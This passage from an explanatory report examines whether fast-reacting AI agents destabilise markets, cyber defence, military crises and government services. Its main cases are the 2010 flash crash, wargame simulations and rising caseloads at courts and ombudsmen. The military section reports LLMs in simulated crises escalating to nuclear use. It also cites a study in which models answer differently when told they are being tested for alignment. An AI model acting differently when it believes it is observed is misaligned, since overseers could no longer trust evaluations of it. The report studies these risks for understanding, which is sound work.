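Adding agents does not have to cause instability, however. If each of the 400 agents still reacts to only about 10 others, C falls to 0.025 and the figure stays at 0.63. Weaker reactions would also help. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents built on large language models (LLMs) followed a given majority less strongly as the group grew.

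The pattern of links matters too. May's model assumes that the effect of one part on another is unrelated to the effect in return. Thorne describes a later correction by Allesina and Tang for predators and prey, where an increase in rabbits helps the foxes but an increase in foxes harms the rabbits. The condition becomes σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two effects and is negative for predators and prey. If ρ is −0.5, the system of 400 is stable again. Agents that push one another in the same direction would have a positive ρ, and at ρ = 0.6 even the system of 100 is slightly unstable. Thorne thinks the useful question is which kinds of structure keep a system stable as it grows.

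Differences in speed can also help keep a system stable. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) simulated a million random systems of each size. Among systems with more than 10 parts, those whose parts responded at different speeds were stable more often than those whose parts all responded at the same speed. On this model, replacing a mix of slow and fast participants with uniformly fast agents could remove a source of stability.

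Findings differ on the effect of short delays between the parts of a system. The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) describes work in which longer delays tend to destabilise large random systems. *Time delays modulate the stability of complex ecosystems* found that small delays can improve stability and that only larger ones do harm. Short delays between AI agents may therefore be useful, even though delays in human correction are not.

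### Agents that adapt to one another

The parts in May's model never change how they react, but many AI agents change their strategies as they learn. Hammond and colleagues expect fast-moving agents to make damaging feedback loops more common, because human overseers have less time to react, as in the 2010 flash crash. They also cite mathematical models in which a few fast elements cause sudden shifts in a mostly slow system, but caution that it's not always clear how well such models fit the real world.

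Learning can also produce endless cycles. A single agent using Q-learning, a standard form of trial-and-error learning, will find the best strategy under modest conditions. Several such agents with partly conflicting aims may never settle, because each one's best strategy changes whenever the others adapt. Hammond and colleagues also describe phase transitions, in which a small change abruptly shifts the behaviour of the whole group. The change might be the arrival of new agents or an adjustment to how often agents try something new.

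Their example of a cycle comes from online advertising. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, studied software that bids for advertising space on behalf of advertisers. An advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible while spending no more than $2 on advertising per sale. The software multiplies all its bids by one number. Much like a thermostat, it raises that number when the cost per sale is below the limit and lowers it when the cost is above.

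Bids always settle with two such bidders but can cycle forever with three. As long as the bids stay within bounds, each advertiser's spending still meets its target on average, so an advertiser who checked only its own long-run results would find nothing wrong. The group has a problem even though no agent is faulty. This is a mathematical result, and the model assumes that the software knows the value of every advertisement exactly and that only the bids change.

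In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues cited theoretical work in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents increases. To their knowledge, nobody had seen such dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that simple bidding software can behave chaotically. When bidders update in large steps, two bidders and two items are enough. Large steps are somewhat like a delay, because a bidder keeps acting on old information until its next update. The proof strengthens the theoretical case but does not show that real advertising markets are chaotic.

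Experiments with frontier agents have found abrupt switching, but apparently not chaos. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) placed 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents on a line of 16 positions. A reward drew them towards position 12, and a bonus representing a regulator's incentive drew them towards position 0. Agents also earned more when they gathered together.

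In all 72 runs on the main grid of settings, the agents bunched up. When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, every agent went to position 0. When the two were close, the random seed (the starting number for the simulation's random choices) determined where the group ended up. Qian infers that interventions on such groups either switch them to a new state or do nothing. If so, a regulator who raises a penalty gradually might see no effect for a long time and then a sudden one. But the agents could read the payoffs and gained by staying together, so some of this abruptness came from the simulation's design.

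*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) simulated traffic in which LLMs drove some of the cars. At 95.7 vehicles per kilometre, stop-and-go waves appeared once LLMs drove about 23% of the cars, even though the models consistently reasoned about safety in their decisions. At 43.5 vehicles per kilometre, the waves did not appear at any share of LLM drivers.

Other results are harder to interpret. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, connected two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model. One type of output made up about 4% of a copy's responses in isolation, but about 25% when it received messages from the other copy. A pre-recorded stream of messages had much the same effect, so the change did not depend on a feedback loop. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that tiny rounding errors can change a single LLM's output unpredictably.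 That might make groups of agents harder to predict, but it is not evidence that interactions between agents are chaotic.

There is also evidence against strong group effects. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of three small models on a grid, where each answered yes or no after seeing its four neighbours' answers. The models' built-in preference for one answer influenced their answers far more than their neighbours did, and the study found no true phase transition. By contrast, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that coordination could amplify, create or overturn individual agents' biases. The strength of agents' influence on one another evidently varies with the model and the task, so applying May's condition requires measuring σ in the setting concerned.

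### Loops that stop by themselves

No real process doubles forever. If AI assistants began with 10 objections to a planning decision and the number doubled every 10 minutes, they would have filed one for each of a city's million residents in under three hours. The surge would be long over before a committee that needs two days could respond. The delay condition shows that the committee could not have steadied the surge, but not how much harm the surge did or whether anyone can undo that harm. Similarly, May's condition shows whether small disturbances grow, but not whether they end in a collapse, a lasting cycle or a harmless new balance.

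Many loops also dampen change. High prices, for example, attract sellers and put off buyers, which brings prices down again. In such loops, r in the delay equation is negative, and the process recovers without correction. A correction weaker than this natural recovery is safe however late it comes, but a stronger one that comes late can cause swings that grow over time where there were none.

Late correction can also upset a process that is holding steady (r = 0), causing swings that grow if kτ is more than about 1.57. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) found a similar threshold in a model of COVID-19 restrictions, where control became unstable if feedback was too slow compared with the time people stayed infectious. It is therefore worth checking whether disturbances in the process grow or fade when nobody intervenes before asking whether people can act quickly enough.

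## Evidence from markets, cyber defence and military crises

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion of their value in 15 minutes, and trading ran at almost eight times the previous day's volume. Most sudden moves in US share prices fade by themselves, but this one kept growing. Regulators and researchers have documented the crash in detail. The evidence from software security and military crises, where minutes or hours can also decide the outcome, is patchier.

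### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US regulators of shares and futures reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 pm, a large investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of 500 large US companies. The fund had set its program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. Selling that many contracts had taken more than five hours on an earlier occasion, when the fund entered some orders by hand and used programs that took price into account.

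High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid large holdings, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

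At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. But for some minutes individual shares kept trading at absurd prices. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from what they had been moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel the trades that were at least 60% off. The rest stood, so someone who had sold a $40 share for $20 got nothing back.

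*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures on the day of the 2010 crash with trading on the three days before. High-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern while prices collapsed. They did not start the crash, but their response to a large sell order amplified it.

This is strong evidence for the first link of the hypothesis, that agents react to one another. It also shows that a damaging loop can form while each program does roughly what its owner set it to do. It gives much less support to the third link, that slower human procedures lose influence. People had little influence for about half an hour, but by the end of the day they had reversed the worst trades, and they later changed the trading rules. They took longer to work out the cause. The joint report came out almost five months after the crash, and in 2015 US prosecutors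 charged a British trader with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash.

### What a head start is worth

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured how much traders gain by reacting first. It used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, which show who lost each race as well as who won. For a typical share in the FTSE 100 index, firms raced for the same trade about once a minute. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, at most a ten-thousandth of the time a blink takes. Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

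The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step, but the total at stake across the world's stock markets was roughly $5 billion a year. The effect on investors resembles a tax of half a penny on every £100 traded.

These figures are direct evidence for the second link, that reacting first brings an advantage. As in the foraging equations, the winners gain mostly at others' expense. The figures also give modest support to the fourth link, worse collective outcomes, because the races make trading more expensive for investors. But the races do not directly displace any human procedure, because nobody deliberated within those few microseconds.

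Other market events are too fast for anyone to stop. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. Each moved a price by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that a king is in danger. The researchers found that the shortest events followed a different statistical pattern from longer ones, and suggested that crowds of competing algorithms were responsible.

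Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offer the simpler explanation that mini flash crashes happen because US rules let a trader send one aggressive order to several exchanges at once. If they are right, many of these crashes did not need agents to react to one another, so the large count provides little evidence about the first link.

Speed can also raise the prices shoppers pay. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large US online retailers. Some retailers could change prices every hour, others once a day or once a week. The fastest retailers charged the least, and the weekly ones charged around 30% more for the same products.

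Brown and MacKay explain this gap without assuming collusion. As in their two-firm example, a slow firm gains little by cutting its price, because a fast rival would undercut it at once. They estimated that average prices were about 5% higher than under ordinary competition. Differences between the retailers other than speed may explain part of the gap, but the result supports the first, second and fourth links together. It also suggests how the third could hold, since a competition authority looking for a secret agreement would find none.

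Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly simple algorithms. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were still rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had language models trade in a simulated share market. The models followed the trading styles in their instructions, and the market could develop price bubbles. He warns that models with similar prompts may all respond to news the same way, which could destabilise prices.

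The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) also warns, in *Financial Stability in Focus*, that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *AI financial crises*, expect AI to compress crises that used to take days or weeks into minutes or hours. If so, a central bank whose committee needs a day to act could not respond in time. These are forecasts, and the flash crash gives some reason for doubt, because prices recovered before any committee could have met.

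### Less time to test a patch

A patch is a software update that fixes a security flaw. Careful organisations test a patch before installing it everywhere, because it may break other programs that rely on the part it changes. This testing is a modest form of deliberation, in which they gather facts and may decide to wait. However, the flaw stays open until they install the patch.

AI both increases the number of software patches and makes it more dangerous to delay them. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites the security firm Qualys's count of more than 1,200 flaws addressed by Microsoft in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. In the same article, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security says that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without the full testing cycle.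 He gives no figure for how often this happens, and his company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

A hypothetical example shows why faster attacks can lead companies to skip testing patches. Suppose a full test lowers the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and that an outage would cost as much as a successful attack. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of exploiting the flaw on any given day, the test is worth a delay of up to 15 days, since 15 × 0.1% equals the 1.5-percentage-point reduction in outage risk. If AI raises the attackers' daily chance to 1%, the limit falls to a day and a half. A company would then be sensible to skip a week-long test, but testing would no longer influence what it installs.

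A string of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this pressure. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the US for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and some Apple services and an internal National Security Agency network went down the next day. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

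The case with the clearest connection to AI happened at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. It blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. The defect took months to cause trouble, so a few more days of testing might not have revealed it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also quote Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity researcher who expects more incidents as AI spreads because much of today's infrastructure was not designed for the computing demands of large AI services.

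More patches could also mean more outages even if every organisation tested as carefully as before. Suppose each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage in a month is about 6% with 60 patches and 70% with 1,200. The outages alone therefore cannot show that people have less time to deliberate. Records of shrinking test times would be better evidence, as would a comparison of how often tested and hurried patches fail. Statements by officials and security experts make the second link plausible here and the third quite likely, but the fourth also depends on how many attacks the hurried patches prevented.

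Much of the rush to patch software may be avoidable. The Straits Times quotes Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of 1,363 that attackers had exploited, or about one in 73. If defenders could tell early which flaws were dangerous, they could test patches for the others at a normal pace. The true share of dangerous flaws is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and quick patching prevents others.

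The pressure might also ease with time. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, considers AI more valuable to defenders than to attackers because it helps defenders find ten times as many flaws. Part of today's surge could be a backlog of old flaws that defenders will eventually clear. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, is less hopeful because AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

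### Crises between simulated states

Language models have never led opposing states in a real war, so the evidence comes from simulations. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), used five models that are now long out of date. In each run, a single model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and, in rare cases, to the use of nuclear weapons.

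Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. The leaders were played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

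In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. When a model threatened or launched a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. These results support the first link, because the models tracked each other's behaviour and often responded to escalation by escalating further.

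Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without one and lost all four it played against other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike (an attack on the opponent's homeland). In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a wide tactical nuclear attack on the last turn. The simulation's random accidents turned this into all-out nuclear war.

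The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time to think about each one, so the results do not prove that haste makes AI dangerous. They show what a model may do when it is losing and has one last chance. Payne also warns that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, which may explain some of the change.

The models also had room to reason. They wrote about 780,000 words over the tournament, three times as many as President Kennedy's advisers spoke in their recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. However, this was only about 37,000 words per game, a seventh of the advisers' total. Writing more did not lead any model to make a concession.

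The design leaves the second and third links untested. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could gain by reacting first, and there were no human officials whose influence could shrink. A comparison with people would help test the fourth link. Payne cites an earlier exercise by Lamparth and colleagues about a crisis between the US and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

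Telling a model to reflect can make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. When they told it to write down privately how it would pursue its goals without provoking others, its average escalation score fell by 28%. When they told it to write about ways to de-escalate, the score fell by 57% and it took no nuclear actions.

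A model can do this kind of reflection in seconds, which suggests that fast decisions do not have to be rash. But the instructions also told the model what to think about, so the extra reflection may not explain all of the improvement. Making the model's answers less random, without adding any reflection, cut the score by 48%.

Other results look much less alarming than Payne's. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, each in several versions. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Actual use was rare, at 1.9% for the model that chose it most often. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

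Repetition may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions, while an average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If players used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of their decisions, and each decision were independent of the others, at least one player would use them in about 45% of such games. Threats between rivals may explain some of the remaining difference.

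Models also answer differently when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that described the question as a test of alignment with human values lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and the rating fell for all 20 models. A model might therefore act differently in a real crisis than in a simulation, though this experiment did not measure by how much.

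AI is more likely to influence decisions to use nuclear weapons through advice than by making them. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of these decisions. The researchers add that language models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive. A leader with ten minutes and one AI-written list of options would make the final choice, but might have little chance to question the list.

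### One minute in Kuwait

An air-defence crew faced a similar problem on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. Patriot is a US missile system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can largely run an engagement by itself. A Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile flying straight at it. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so a minute was probably enough for them to avoid the mistake without any complex reasoning.

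But the crew had little information to base a decision on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could not see the wider airspace and could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic identification signal, probably because of a power failure, and the crew lacked the codes for a second identification check. Their computer also used very broad criteria for identifying enemy missiles, which were not specific to those that Iraq had.

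The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. They followed the rules they had. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found no negligence.

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile units fired at 11 targets, two of them friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, traces these mistakes to decisions made years earlier. As threats became more sophisticated, designers added automation, and the crew's job gradually shifted from operating the system to supervising it, but training and staffing did not keep up.

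This gradual shift is a real-world example of delegation under pressure. People still formally made the decision, but they depended on the computer's classification and had little reason to doubt it. The case supports the third link and, for these two aircraft, the fourth. It is not evidence for the first, because the accident did not involve AI agents reacting to one another.

The second accident shows how an added delay can fail. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the loss of the Tornado, the Army had units keep their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready and destroyed a US Navy F-18.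 The officer had either not known about the automatic mode or forgotten it under pressure.

More human control would not have been safer in every situation. Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. After the second accident, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the war and Patriot units did not fire again, so the restriction was never tested against such an attack.

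## Evidence from government services and consultations

Public bodies usually have weeks or months to decide, so speed alone is seldom a problem for them, and the volume of cases is a greater threat. An office with too many cases can decide them too late to help, or keep up by giving each one less attention. Counting new cases is not enough to detect either problem. An observer also needs to know how many cases the office decides, how long the undecided ones have waited, and whether its decisions are as careful as before.

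### Eighty-four possible floods

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey of agentic flooding. Schmitz and colleagues use the term for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, substantially straining it. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search. Many of their cases therefore involve no agent in the stricter sense of a system that acts with little step-by-step direction.

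The researchers surveyed 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and freedom of information, in 12 countries. They used an AI model with web search to identify 2,288 services that might be affected. They included a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to make, there was good evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly linked the change to AI. A human reviewer checked every case. This left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions.

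Public services and courts made up 73% of the cases. The other 27% involved channels for taking part in government or scrutinising it, such as consultations and information requests. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Both changes occurred in 42 cases. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for many separate misjudgements across countries and services. This argument has some force, but officials follow the same news, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. Only 25 cases include figures for several years, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers therefore make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused. The dataset also cannot show what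 share of services AI has strained, because the search collected only positive cases. The search may well have missed some of these, since officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a short online form.

In nearly all the cases, an AI model writes the text and a person submits it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. The cases are therefore evidence of overload, but not of the first link of the hypothesis, that AI agents react to one another. If a thousand tenants each ask a chatbot for a letter, the chatbots do not form a multi-agent system, because they do not respond to one another.

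Two of the cases bear directly on the third link, in which slower human procedures lose influence. Authorities dismissed responses in batches during consultations on environmental reviews in Germany and energy plans in Japan. Little information is lost if a batch contains only copies of one letter, but more is lost if some letters add new facts. Across the whole dataset, though, Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and think services are unlikely to collapse.

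### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues also built a risk matrix of 13 factors. Five affect how likely a flood is:

- what agents can do
- how many people have access to them
- how easily agents can use the service's website or forms
- how much effort an application used to take
- how much the applicant stands to gain

The other eight factors affect how much damage a flood of requests would do. They include the service's spare capacity, any legal duty to answer each request, and budgets set on the assumption that many entitled people will never apply. The near-term risk is highest where a successful application is worth money and the difficulty of applying used to keep people away, as with court claims and tax returns. The matrix is based on theory and earlier surges as well as the 84 cases, and nobody has yet tested its predictions.

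Rent appeals in England fit the description of a high-risk service. Under rules in force since May 2026, a tenant can ask a tribunal to review a proposed increase. Loosemore (2026), in *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI*, points out that an appeal costs £47 and takes more than four months on average, and that the tenant doesn't pay the increase while waiting. A 4% rise on the average rent of about £1,500 a month is £60 a month, so a four-month delay saves £240 even if the tenant has a weak case and loses.

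Only about 0.1% of tenants appeal, which Loosemore attributes to the hassle. He predicts that personal agents such as Meta's Muse will remove the hassle and make the system unsustainable. A feedback loop could form, because more appeals would lengthen the queue, and every extra month in the queue would save each tenant another £60, which would make appealing more attractive.

### How a queue behaves near its limit

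Suppose an office can decide 3,000 cases a year. Cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of work, and go through one at a time. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the long-run average time from arrival to decision, in years, is

1/(capacity − arrivals).

| Arrivals per year | Spare capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 400 | Average of 0.9 days |
| 2,900 | 100 | Average of 3.7 days |
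| 7,000 | None | Backlog grows by 4,000 cases a year |

A 12% increase in arrivals, from 2,600 to 2,900, makes people wait four times as long. The waits are short because this office works without interruption and cases arrive one at a time. If cases came in batches of 20, as they might after a campaign, the average wait would be about 10 days with 2,600 arrivals and 38 days with 2,900.

At 7,000 arrivals a year, the average wait keeps growing. After one year, 4,000 cases are waiting, which is 16 months' work. After three years, 12,000 are waiting, and a new applicant will wait four years for a decision. To keep up without more staff, the office would have to cut the time it spends on each case from seven hours to three.

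Longer submissions can have the same effect even if the number of submissions doesn't rise. If they add 10% to the work on each case, capacity falls to 2,727 cases, and with 2,600 arrivals the average time triples to 2.9 days. If they add 20%, capacity falls to 2,500, which is below the number of arrivals, so a backlog builds.

British councils may be facing this second problem. An organisation of local government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Guardian. The longest known example is about 200 pages. By contrast, Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025-26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak. A count would miss most of the extra work if those requests also grew longer.

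### What the housing ombudsman's figures measure

The UK's Housing Ombudsman makes the final decision in disputes between social landlords and their residents. Сизов (2026) reports in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian news article, that complaints to the Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025) suggests that these figures are instead for decisions the office issued, which rose from 2,641 to 7,008 in two years. New cases for formal investigation were much higher throughout.

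| Financial year | New formal cases | Decisions | Decided within 12 months | Acceptable in quality reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 2,253 | 2,185 | 100% | 96% |
| 2021-22 | 4,001 | 2,618 | 100% | 95% |
| 2022-23 | 5,109 | 2,641 | 87% | 97% |
| 2023-24 | 8,176 | 5,465 | 62% | 95% |
| 2024-25 | 11,349 | 7,008 | 89% | 95% |

The figures that seem to show a flood thus partly reflect growing capacity. Demand grew faster than capacity, and the ombudsman has fallen behind it every year. But new cases had already risen by 78% in 2021-22, before ChatGPT existed. According to Local Government Lawyer, the ombudsman attributed an early spike to poor housing conditions, new laws, media attention and the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a toddler who had lived in a mouldy flat. The 2024-25 report names AI, which makes complaining easier, as one reason to expect demand to stay high. AI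 probably contributed to the later growth, but these figures cannot show how much.

Other complaints bodies face the same uncertainty. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints about English local services in 2025-26, up 33%, the steepest rise in a decade. In January 2026, the Ombudsman was still working with another ombudsman to find out why demand was increasing across the UK, according to an earlier issue (2026). The Property Ombudsman, a separate body, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes this to housing reform and greater awareness of rights, as well as AI.

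The Housing Ombudsman is overloaded. It slowed down badly in 2023-24 and then partly recovered, but its internal quality scores barely moved, which suggests that it has not lost the capacity to consider its cases. It also still has influence, since landlords carried out 99% of its orders within three months. However, satisfaction among residents who lost their cases fell from 68% to 53% in two years, which the ombudsman links to longer waits. Its target for the share of cases decided within 12 months can also be met while undecided cases get older. The Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026) replaces that target with a better one, a limit of 20% on the share of open cases that are more than a year old.

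The Housing Ombudsman's business plan (2026) forecasts 60% more new cases in 2026-27 and over 21,000 open cases by the end of 2027-28 if nothing changes. To prevent this, the Ombudsman is adding almost 80 caseworkers and raising the annual fee that landlords pay from £8.03 to £9.64 per home. It has also introduced shorter reports and will use narrower investigations for low-risk cases. It aims to issue nearly 20,000 decisions in the year at £1,730 each, down from £3,020 in 2023-24. That saving could come from less wasted work or from less scrutiny. The Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27 consultation feedback report* (2026) records fears among both residents and landlords that faster investigations would be less fair.

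The consultation on the plan drew 131 responses, five more than the year before. Evidently, making text easier to produce does not sharply increase submissions through every channel, even at an organisation with record demand.

### Credit complaints and a go-kart track

Сизов also reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold between 2022 and 2025. This is weak evidence of crowding out. Firms were filing claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds long before chatbots, so some of the growth may have little to do with AI. The total also doesn't show how many complaints got proper attention.

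A planning case in Sydney better illustrates the workload. When a go-kart track was at risk of losing its lease, its operators appealed for help on social media. With help from AI, their supporters sent the council 3,682 submissions on one application, compared with a previous record of 800 (Scully and Henderson, 2026, *Building the Canals Before the Flood*). Almost all the new submissions were in favour.

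The operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take council staff 45 days to read. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take about 24 hours, or three working days. The submissions averaged 94 words, so 45 working days would allow about six minutes for each, which is plausible if staff must also record it, check it and summarise any new point. The burden depends heavily on what the council has to do with each submission. A council could manage three days of reading for one application, but not for fifty at once.

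### Plaintiffs without lawyers

The most detailed measurements come from US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, their share had reached 22.3%.

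The share of cases in which people represented themselves had been almost flat for more than a decade. After ChatGPT came out, it began to climb gradually, by about three percentage points a year, as would be expected if people were slowly learning to use a new tool. The increase remained after Cohen-Sasson allowed for court district, type of case and the pandemic, but other causes could still have contributed. The change varied by type of case, with self-representation rising sharply in civil rights cases, for example, but falling in immigration and social security cases.

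Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a case. All came from self-represented plaintiffs in two categories where their share had risen sharply. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, certain words and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so the study subtracted the share of earlier complaints that scored highly. The remaining increase was 13.9% among freely drafted complaints and 4.3% among those on standard court forms.

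This measures visible signs of AI rather than actual use. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then writes the complaint unaided would probably go undetected. The proportion of flagged complaints closely tracked the number of ChatGPT users, but any two rising trends will correlate. Stronger evidence is that all three features appeared together in 8.3% of freely drafted complaints after ChatGPT's release, up from 2.1% before. They also coincided far more often than chance would predict.

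The flagged complaints cited more law but did no better in court. Among freely drafted complaints in cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but 47 flagged judgments are too few to make this difference meaningful.

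Timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals. Flagged complaints became more common over the period, so they were newer on average than unflagged ones. Newer cases that have already ended are more likely to have ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending.

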